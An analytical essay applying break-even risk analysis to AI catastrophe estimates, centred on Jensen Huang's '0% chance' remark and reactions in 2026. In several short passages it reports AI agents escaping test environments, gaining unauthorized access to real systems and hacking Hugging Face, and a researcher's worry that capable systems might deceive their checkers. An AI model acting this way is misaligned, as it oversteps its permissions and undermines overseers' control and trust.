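# Why a near-zero estimate of AI catastrophe can coexist with calls for serious preparation

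## What a near-zero estimate settles and what it leaves open

A near-zero estimate is a claim that the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is zero or too small to be worth quantifying. Some people who give such an estimate also want serious safety work. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has put the chance at 0% and still called for safety engineering. Whether the two positions are consistent depends on what the estimate covers, how bad the catastrophe would be, what the preparation costs and how much of the danger it removes. Analysts have weighed these factors for decades when studying dams, spacecraft and terrorism, and their methods also apply to AI.

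Probability in this debate means degree of belief, since nobody can run the next century a thousand times and count the catastrophes. A person who says "1%" is about as confident that a catastrophe will happen as they would be of drawing the one black ball from a bag of a hundred. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. The term was mostly researchers' shorthand until September 2026. That month, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views, and the wider public learned that people in the field routinely give estimates of 10%, 20% and higher.

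A p(doom) is usually much vaguer than a weather forecast. The National Weather Service defines its probability of precipitation as the chance of a measurable amount at a given point during a specified period. People who state a p(doom) often define the outcome loosely and don't specify the period or their assumptions, and surveys suggest that this matters. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) gave each AI researcher one of three wordings of a question. The median answer was 5% for future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and still 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years". It was 10% for human inability to control AI causing the same outcome, though that looks like the narrower event. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one wording, but a twofold difference between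 estimates seems too small to mean much.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, shows a much larger gap. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, on a version of the first question that added a parenthetical with the word "unimpeded". The comparison can't show how much the extra word contributed, because the audience was self-selected, the answers came in bands, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

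### The break-even rule

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of $5 million. Tail risk is the risk of very unlikely but very large losses. The expected loss from such a risk is hard to judge by feel because the probability is tiny and the size is enormous. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman observed in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) that people focus on the magnitude of such a risk and exaggerate it when it arouses outrage, but focus on its probability and shrug it off when it arouses little.

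Multiplying the two gives a rule for when to prepare. Let *p* be the probability, over some period, of a loss *L* if nobody makes the preparation. The preparation costs *C* over the same period and removes a fraction *f* of the probability. Expected loss then falls from *pL* to (1 − *f*)*pL*, a saving of *fpL*. Someone neutral to risk, who values a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 million exactly as much as a sure $1,000, should prepare when *fpL* is greater than *C*. Dividing both sides by *fL* gives

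*p* > *C* / (*fL*)

and the quantity on the right is the break-even probability.

Suppose a dam's failure would cost $5 billion, and a programme of inspection and repair costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of failure. The programme breaks even if the chance of failure without it is 1 in 2,500 a year ($1 million divided by $2.5 billion).

| Yearly chance of failure without the programme | Expected loss per year | Saved by halving the chance | Net of the $1 million cost |
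|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | $2.5 million | +$1.5 million |
| 1 in 2,500 | $2 million | $1 million | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | −$750,000 |

If the loss is finite and the preparation costs something, there is therefore a probability below which the preparation is not worth its cost. The size of the loss alone cannot justify preparing without some view about *p* and *f*. In this example, real dams fail at close to the break-even rate. A table of old failure records in Water Power Magazine has an overall average of 4 failures per 10,000 dam-years, which is exactly the break-even rate of 1 in 2,500. The individual studies behind it range from 0.4 per 10,000 in Japan to 7 per 10,000 in one American count. An owner who used the American figure would expect the programme to save $1.75 million a year and would run it, while one who used the Japanese figure would expect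 it to save $100,000 a year and would cancel it.

The rule can also count heavily against preparation. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied it to American counterterrorism. They put the extra yearly spending since September 11, 2001 at $75 billion and assumed, generously in their view, that it removed 45% of the risk. To break even, the spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day, if each cost $100 million. If each attack cost $200 billion, on the scale of September 11, it would have to stop about one a year.

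An official who cannot estimate *p* can still calculate the break-even value and judge whether the true probability is plausibly higher. Government officials often use the method this way. According to the law-review article *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, the White House budget office strongly recommends that agencies provide break-even values, a practice it calls threshold analysis. The method doesn't settle the question when the plausible range extends both above and below the break-even value, as the range from the dam records does.

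People who worry about AI disagree about how much the exact number matters. An online post, *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, argued that anything above 1% is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, so knowing where the figure falls between 1% and 99% changes little. One commenter, who works on setting priorities, disagreed strongly and would have chosen reliable values over billions of dollars for risk reduction, because those values would settle budgets and how long to delay a release for testing. Another pointed out that the most important risk is not automatically the best one to work on, because the probability still has to be multiplied by the change the work can make, which is the *f* in the rule. The post's argument also covers only estimates above 1%. When an estimate is far lower, its order of magnitude can change the decision,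 as it does for the dam.

*L* can include deaths as well as money. Economists put a dollar figure on deaths using the value of a statistical life. They look at what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, and scale that up to one expected death avoided. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis* gives an American figure of $9 million. If the dam's failure would also kill 100 people, *L* rises to $5.9 billion and the break-even probability falls from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 2,950, a smaller shift than many people would expect.

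The programme in the example is prevention, meaning spending that makes a loss less likely. Economists call this self-protection. Insurance pays out after a loss but does not make the loss less likely, so *f* is zero and people buy it for another reason, usually because they dislike large losses. Resilience is the ability to absorb many kinds of shock and recover, and people can build it without forecasting which shock will come. All three are called "preparation", but an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

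### Exact zero and rounded zero

If *p* is exactly zero, then *fpL* is zero however large *L* is, and preparation against that event is worthless. Any method that gives a different answer is wrong. Mueller and Stewart report that the US Department of Homeland Security frequently used such a method, scoring a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack on an 80-point scale, scoring the likelihood of attack on a 20-point scale, and adding the two. Under that procedure, a vulnerable and important target gets protection even if the chance of an attack on it is zero.

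An exact zero has a second and odder property: no evidence can ever revise it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a degree of belief, sets the new probability of a hypothesis *H* after evidence *E* at

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

and if P(*H*) starts at zero, the right-hand side stays at zero whatever the evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley concluded that people should keep probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic, such as 2 + 2 = 4. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a letter of 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they were mistaken. Lindley's own example was the moon being made of green cheese. Give it one chance in a million if you like, but give it something, or astronauts coming home with samples of the cheese will leave you unmoved.

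Evidence can raise a very small probability estimate, but it leaves an estimate of exactly zero unchanged. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million, then sees evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Their estimate rises to about one in a thousand. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about one half.

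In ordinary speech, a "zero" chance is usually a rounded number. The Weather Service's list of rain chances starts at 0, 10 and 20 percent, so its "0 percent" presumably covers small chances as well as none. The same goes for a person who says "zero" in an interview, unless they add that the thing is impossible. Rounding is harmless when the decision would be the same anywhere in the range. For the dam, however, chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 both round to 0%, and the programme saves more than it costs at the first but loses money at the second. A listener can infer from a rounded zero roughly how worried the speaker is, but not whether the speaker's estimate is above or below the break-even probability.

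### Five ways the two positions can fit together

People usually justify preparation by the size of the stakes. Even if *p* is tiny, *L* is so large that their product is still worth paying to reduce. This is the break-even argument, and it requires at least rough values for all four numbers. Economists have built spending models for AI on the same pattern. The loss must also come from the event that the spending is meant to address. Mueller and Stewart's most extreme case is a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York, with losses of up to $5 trillion. The $75 billion a year would break even if it prevented one such attack every thirty years. They argue that anyone who finds that likely should favor spending on reducing the risk of nuclear terrorism, rather than tens of billions a year on general protection measures.

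A near-zero estimate may cover only one outcome, one period, or one person. A constant yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century. After 2001, Gregory Treverton, a risk analyst at the RAND Corporation, used to tell audiences that anyone's probability of being killed by a terrorist was essentially zero and that they should do nothing to protect their homes. That was sound advice for a household, but a government has reason to care about deaths across the whole country. Mueller and Stewart put an American's chance at about 1 in 3.5 million a year, which still amounts to roughly 90 deaths a year nationwide.

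Dam safety shows how a risk estimate can leave out serious outcomes. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western states, long concentrated on the chance of a breach. In February 2017, the spillway at Oroville Dam in California was badly damaged without a breach. More than 180,000 people had to leave their homes, and reconstruction cost over $1 billion. The Bureau's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) now direct its teams to consider such incidents too, and warn that they will generally be more likely than a breach. Similarly, a near-zero estimate of the chance of human extinction doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. Someone can make this point without disputing the extinction estimate, but they need at least a rough estimate for the outcomes it leaves out.

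Sometimes the estimate is low because it assumes that the preparation gets done. The *p* in the break-even rule has to be the probability *without* the preparation, and using the wrong one can reverse a decision. Suppose the dam's yearly chance of failure is 1 in 2,000 without the programme and 1 in 4,000 with it. The programme saves an expected $1.25 million a year and costs $1 million, so it is worth funding. But an accountant who sees only the current figure of 1 in 4,000, and compares it with the break-even 1 in 2,500, will cancel it.

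This reply is easy to abuse, because supporters of any precaution can credit it for the absence of disaster. But it can be checked by estimating how much harm the precaution would have had to prevent to be justified. Mueller and Stewart did this for counterterrorism. By established risk conventions, a hazard starts to become unacceptable at about one death per 100,000 people a year. By that standard, current counterterrorism measures would be justified only if they stopped attacks that would otherwise kill more than 3,000 people in the United States every year, and Mueller and Stewart found nothing in the record to suggest that they do. The equivalent check for AI needs two risk estimates from the same person, one with the safety work and one without, but people rarely give both.

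A near-zero estimate may also be wrong. *Probing the improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) argues that an estimate is suspect when the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is much larger than the estimate itself. The standard example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2023), reports that NASA's managers told the official inquiry they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Anyone who calls for preparation because a near-zero estimate may be wrong still needs a rough numerical judgement of how reliable the estimate is. Such doubt is often a reason to study the risk further before building anything. When the Bureau of Reclamation has low confidence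 in a risk estimate, for example, its staff are to start by improving the estimate.

Preparation may also be worthwhile because it guards against more likely harms. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, the researcher Sebastian Benthall (2026) breaks risk into a hazard, the thing exposed to it, and that thing's vulnerability, and complains that talk of extinction blurs all three. In one popular scenario, AI helps someone design a supervirus. Benthall points out that the direct hazard is the virus, and that someone may eventually make it without AI if it is feasible at all. Anyone who takes the scenario seriously should want stronger public-health institutions and liability rules that discourage people from making superviruses by any means.

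Supporters of preparations that also help with ordinary problems can justify them even if the probability of AI catastrophe is exactly zero. Ordinary epidemics, for example, are reason enough to fund disease surveillance. This argument supports only measures with such a second use, which include good computer security. It gives no reason to fund research into, for example, whether a highly capable AI system would resist being switched off, unless that research also turns out to help with more common failures.

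### "Big bang, low bar"

Price's essay argues that, in general, the larger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. The break-even rule works the same way, since doubling *L* halves the probability at which a given preparation is worthwhile. Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. He argued that whoever wants to dismiss a catastrophic risk should bear the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing one is so harmful. Criminal courts likewise put the heavier burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person does such serious harm. In Price's view, relevant expertise doesn't remove the burden on those dismissing a risk unless they have also asked how likely they are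 to be mistaken and whether that likelihood is low enough for a risk of this size.

Price takes his benchmark from commercial aviation, which has roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. It is crude because a flight is a natural unit and AI has no obvious equivalent. The limit could apply to a year, to a new model or to the whole future of the technology, and the total risk allowed would differ enormously between them.

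Price considers two objections. The first is that engineers have objective probabilities and AI forecasters do not. He replies that the difference is one of degree, because no large statistical trials supported the *Challenger* warnings either, and people who cannot avoid a choice must rely on rough expert judgement. That seems right. The second objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything, provided somebody claims it could cause a large enough disaster. Price concedes that this is a reasonable point and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He then sets the objection aside for AI, because the probabilities that experts claim there are far from tiny. This reply works for a bystander weighing up the experts, but much less well for someone who has heard them out and still believes the chance is near zero. That person can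 reach Price's conclusion only by admitting that their estimate may be wrong.

The slogan also leaves out *C* and *f*. Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier's objection that worst-case thinking is "only half of the cost-benefit equation", which would apply to a reader who took "low bar" as an instruction to spend. But Price's principle is about taking a risk seriously, and that can mean cheap measures such as commissioning a study, listening to the engineers or keeping the question open.

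The Bureau of Reclamation separates the two in practice. Its guideline for a dam is a yearly failure chance of 1 in 10,000. Above that, the case grows for reducing the risk *or understanding it better*. If a failure could kill 100 people, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. That is far below the break-even probability of about 1 in 2,950 for the $1 million programme, but the figures don't conflict, because the guideline is for deciding which risks need attention and doesn't account for the cost of reducing them.

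The line stops falling at one in a million, however many people live downstream. The bureau reasons that further spending below that level becomes uneconomic and would compete with spending on dams much more likely to fail. It still expects its engineers to look for cheap, practical improvements below the line, and to look harder where more lives are at stake. But it rules out work whose cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, such as rebuilding an entire spillway to cut the yearly chance of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million.

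## Jensen Huang's "0% chance" and his call for safety engineering

Huang gave his figure in reply to a specific warning that followed a bad summer for the leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

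On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his claim that senior people phrase this sensibly for the press but express fear in private. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains his complaint that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

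Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. His own estimate, which was not a company forecast, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at more than 10% over the next ten years. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

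Little of this was new. Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, compared with more than 100 million for Coxon's. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centers had primed the public, and cites research on "availability cascades", in which people find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he is right.

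Huang answered over the next two weeks. At a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10, he attributed the current talk about cybersecurity to an industry "getting ready to launch some products", as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports. "2030 is not going to be the end of the world," he then told CBS News. "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that he also called concerns about AI safety legitimate and argued that AI companies should put engineering resources into safety and verification. He advised going as fast as possible, "but not faster than we should".

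On September 23 the *New York Times* published Huang's interview on the podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*. Much of it concerned the OpenAI agents that had escaped and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Huang's advice to a company whose product isn't ready was "don't ship the product", as Dina reports in *'Don't ship the product'* (2026). He went further about any lab that claims it cannot contain its tests, saying "we have to shut the labs down".

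### What the 0% covers

Huang's 0% estimate is for one outcome, the end of the world, and one date, 2030. Revell (2026) kept the date in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*. *Fortune* omitted it from the summary of Hong's article, reporting that Huang gave a 0% chance of "AI doomsday". CBS News' own headline, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, describes his attitude fairly but is also broader than his statement.

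He probably chose that year because Coxon had written "by the end of the decade". Hubinger's period runs about six years longer. Klein also asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. The press has attached Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% to several outcomes: human extinction in one Axios report, "AI-driven catastrophe" in Lichtenberg's article, and societal collapse in Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026).

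| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | None | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade |
| Huang | 0% | The end of the world | By 2030 |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Extinction, catastrophe or societal collapse, depending on the report | None reported |

Huang and Hubinger could therefore both be right. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over the decade, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, which would contradict Huang's 0%. But someone who thinks nobody has yet built the dangerous systems could put nearly all of the 10% after 2030. On Klein's show, Huang went further and rejected Hinton's 10% without mentioning a date, but he was calling the number unfounded, which he could do without having a lower one in mind.

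Huang's 0% is presumably rounded. If it stands for a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that would kill eight billion people, the expected toll is eight million deaths, enough to justify a great deal of preparation. Nothing in the interview supports or rules out a chance of 1 in 1,000.

### Which reading fits him

Huang's position is consistent if his 0% covers only the end of the world by 2030 and he wants safety work because of other, likelier harms. His words support both parts of this reading. The dangers he discussed with Klein were agents that escape from tests and companies that ship unsafe products. Such an escape had just happened, and either danger would be a good reason to spend money on containment even if human extinction were impossible.

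The idea that his estimate assumes the safety work gets done has weaker support. "If we're compromising safety, that can't happen," he told CBS, and he has also argued that doom talk deters investments that would make AI safer, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*. Both remarks imply that safety depends on what people do, but he gave no second figure for a world in which the safety work isn't done. He also thinks most labs currently put their effort in the wrong place, so a flat 0% would be odd if his estimate depended on their reform.

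Huang's case for safety work resembles that of a manufacturer who wants a product to work and wants to avoid lawsuits. He did not use expected-loss reasoning, which would hold that even a tiny chance of losing everything is worth effort to reduce. He also did not argue that his own estimate might be mistaken. He raised the possibility of error only about Hinton, who once advised medicine to stop training radiologists.

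### What the estimate changes

Huang still asks for a lot of safety work. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expects the labs to reverse their balance. If all their current work outside capability counts as safety and verification, that share would rise fourfold, from 20% to 80%. The comparison with chips is limited, however, because engineers can check a circuit against a written specification, and nobody has a complete specification for how an AI agent should behave.

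Huang described the Hugging Face incident as two engineering problems: containment, which means isolating agents while people test them, and alignment, which he explained as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. Hubinger worries that a sufficiently capable system might understand those prohibitions and still get around them, or deceive the people checking, in which case a better list of prohibitions would not help. The two men probably disagree more about whether alignment is mostly a matter of specifying rules than about the probability of catastrophe.

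They also differ about who should act. Huang wants companies to do the engineering, and existing civil and criminal law to punish those that don't. He held this view before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that in July he was already warning the Trump administration not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the industry to slow down and has proposed independent safety evaluators, common standards and international cooperation. The two disagree about new rules and a slower pace, but not about outside checks, since Huang told Klein that he supports third-party safety auditors.

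A low estimate weakens the case for a slowdown much more than the case for testing. Suppose better testing at the labs is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is at least 1 in 100,000, and an industry-wide slowdown would reduce the risk by the same proportion but cost a thousand times as much. The slowdown would then be worth its cost only if the chance were at least 1%. Hubinger's estimate justifies both measures, while an estimate of 1 in 10,000 justifies only the testing.

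Huang's reliance on existing law also depends on his estimate. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm by making them pay for the harm they cause. It works less well when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, and it doesn't work for human extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Someone who is confident that the worst outcomes won't happen can therefore leave the matter to the courts, which wouldn't be enough for someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction.

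Part of the policy dispute is about competitive pressure, not the probability of catastrophe. In their letter, which had more than 1,300 signatures by the time of Klein's interview, the employees say that competition makes it very hard for any one company to slow down alone. Huang rejected this and said that no one is pushing the labs to ship untested products. If he is right, a worried company can take longer. If the employees are right, that company would fall behind a less careful one, and only an agreement or a rule binding all of them would help.

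Huang's sharpest charge against the labs is that "they're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," as he told CBS. He told Klein that it was new to him for chief executives to want exemptions from antitrust or product liability rules in order to slow down. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and could bar an agreement to slow down together, so people who believe that no company can slow down alone have an honest reason to ask for an exception. The terms of that exception would matter, because they may also be asking for permission to run a cartel. Relief from product liability is harder to defend, because it would weaken a penalty for shipping something unsafe.

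### Huang's objections to the warnings

Huang says that a figure like 10% is "not grounded on science", even when it comes from a scientist. Hinton largely agrees, and called such estimates a "wild guess" on CNN in August. But if there is too little evidence for 10%, there is also too little for a precise 0%. Huang can reasonably reply that his claim is easier to support because it covers only about four years, to 2030, and a very extreme outcome. That argument would be much weaker for a forecast to 2040.

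He also says that the doomers' "track record is horrible". Hinton's advice about radiologists is fair evidence that Hinton can be overconfident about how fast AI will replace people. It is weak evidence about extinction, because track records are little help in judging predictions of that kind. Hubinger's decade has barely begun, and if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it.

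He also complains that frightening people does harm. It could put young people off college, he told Klein, by convincing them that AI will take the jobs they would train for, and it is reducing local support for data centers. The college claim is plausible, but he offered no figures for it in the reported remarks. The timing of the data-center backlash counts against his other claim. Three trackers cited by Lichtenberg date majority opposition to February and March 2026, six months before Coxon's post. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents were worried about electricity rates. Even if a warning does harm, it can still be true, and the harm is a reason to word it carefully and check it before publishing.

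Huang told CBS that the people issuing the warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he admitted that he didn't know what the reasons were. Axios reports critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them as incumbents, and Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. But this theory doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, but publicly saying that his employer had no plan for its most dangerous product was unlikely to help it sell shares.

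Nvidia's interest is just as plain. It supplies chips to most of the industry's leading companies, AI demand has made it the most valuable company in the world, and a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. Huang told Klein that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold, so even the safety work he favors would be good for business. This doesn't make him wrong, just as the share sale doesn't make Hubinger wrong. What people say against their own interest deserves some extra weight, and each side has an example. Coxon gave up equity, and Huang said that labs unable to contain their experiments should close, even though those labs are his customers.

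### Whether talk of doom distracts

Ruberry reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (2026) that Huang called existential fears a "distraction" in the same week that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity. Critics who worry about biased algorithms and misinformation have long made the same accusation. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the critics' version of this claim.

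*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Reading the catastrophic headlines did not make people less concerned about present harms, and participants remained much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

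The experiments are good evidence of how headlines affect ordinary readers' concerns, but Huang's claim is mostly about investors, engineers and lawmakers, who have limited money and time. A senator who spends a month on a superintelligence bill has a month less to work on fraud, even if the senator is still just as concerned about fraud. The study also tested brief exposure to headlines, not a month of saturation coverage like that of September 2026.

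Some advocates of AI regulation have a related doubt about extinction messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that extinction messages have not produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their finding is a reason to word campaigns differently, but it doesn't show that extinction messages distract from other issues.

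### What the public made of it

Before the episode, many Americans took the risk of extinction from AI seriously but didn't care much about it. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

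The latest of the polls that followed, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was released on September 30 and found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Its question differs from the one that produced the earlier 27%, so the two figures don't show that belief in extinction rose. A person can be very concerned about a 1% chance of dying. The month's coverage also didn't displace more familiar fears. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed since March. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would lead us to expect this pattern.

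Concern also differs by party. In a September 18–21 poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

On policy, the public is closer to Amodei than to Huang. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% would not. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a problem for both sides of this dispute. Many of those who want the standards evidently don't expect a catastrophe. If 27% of adults still considered extinction likely in September, at least 59% wanted the standards without considering it likely. Even if the 27% had doubled over the summer, that group would still be at least 32% of adults.

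## Low estimates from people who want more safety work

Others besides Huang think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and still want safety work, but they mean very different things by "unlikely". One essayist's estimate is 2.76%. Published lists give the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, more than 270 times lower, and several others give no number. An argument for safety work that holds if the risk is 2.76% can fail if it is 0.01%.

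### Five reasons, tried at 0.01%

The essayist with the 2.76% figure wants both faster AI innovation and more safety measures. The figure is the chance that AI dooms humanity within 15 years, and the essay offers five reasons for people with low estimates to support safety work. (It also rounds 2.76% to 1 in 30, though 1 in 36 is closer, so the decimal places don't mean much.)

People with low estimates want more safety work mainly because the stakes are so large. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and the essayist expects it to grow at least tenfold over a century, so they value humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion) or more. A 1 in 1,000 risk is then an expected loss of at least $1 trillion, and the essayist concludes that people should be willing to pay $1 trillion to fight it. That conclusion assumes the money would remove the entire risk. If it removed a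 tenth, it would buy only $100 billion worth of safety at the $1 quadrillion valuation. With a risk estimate of 0.01%, the same reasoning still supports spending on safety, but far less of it, since complete protection would be worth $100 billion and a programme that removes 1% of the risk would be worth $1 billion.

The essayist also argues that anyone's forecast could be wrong, because forecasting AI draws on more fields than one person can master. This argument is stronger for lower estimates. Suppose someone at 0.01% allows a 1% chance that they have misunderstood the problem and that a better-informed person would say 3%. Their overall estimate should then quadruple to about 0.04%. Someone at 2.76% who allows a 1% chance that the better figure is 10% moves only to 2.83%. The essayist considers only the possibility that a guess is too low. Guessing too high also matters at 2.76%, but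 an estimate of 0.01% can be too high by at most 0.01 percentage points.

The third reason compares two mistakes. Too much caution would sacrifice some innovation, which is a finite loss, while too little could mean losing everything, which the essay calls a near-infinite loss. This argument fails at 0.01%. An infinite loss would justify any expense at any probability above zero, which is too strong a conclusion, and the essay has already given survival a finite dollar value. At that value, a 0.01% risk cannot justify a measure that costs more than 0.1% of one year's world output, and a long pause in AI development could easily cost more than that. At the essayist's 2.76%, the ceiling is $27.6 trillion, over a quarter of a year's output, so a pause might be worth the expense to the essayist but not to someone at 0.01%.

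The other two reasons barely depend on the estimate. One is that governments can promote innovation and safety together by choosing policies that guard against harm without slowing progress much. This argument holds at an estimate of 0.01%, and even at zero if the policies also prevent ordinary failures, but it doesn't support policies that would slow progress more. The last reason is political. The essayist expects that people who lose their jobs to AI will demand regulation, and wants people who like the technology to help write the rules before someone hostile does. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could accept this argument, but it would only give them a reason to care who drafts the regulations, not a reason to fund research on controlling superintelligence.

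### Gowers and the eight million lives

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then set up the institute and invited Gowers to join the panel. Gowers was not an expert and did not share Tsimerman's level of concern, but he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and, with stakes this high, wanted as many people as possible thinking seriously about the question.

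He also calculates that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. In a world of about 8.3 billion people, that is correct if he means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 5% to 4.9%, which gives 8.3 million. If he meant a thousandth of the existing risk, 5% would fall only to 4.995%, and the expected number of lives saved would be about 415,000.

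The calculation has a limit, because nobody can remove more probability than there is.

| Chance of extinction without the work | Expected lives saved by removing all of it | Expected lives saved by removing a thousandth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 830 million | 830,000 |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | 8,300 |
| 0.01% | 830,000 | 830 |
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | 8 |

The mathematicians could save eight million expected lives only if the risk is at least about 0.1%, and at exactly 0.1% they would have to eliminate the danger by themselves. For someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, the most anyone could save is 830,000 expected lives.

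Even a 0.01% risk means a lot of expected deaths. Suppose an institute like this one cost $50 million. At $9 million per statistical life, it would break even by saving six expected lives, which means removing about 1/150,000 of the risk. The difficulty is the "if" in Gowers's sentence, because nobody has a good way to tell whether a research programme will remove 1/150,000 of a risk or nothing. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

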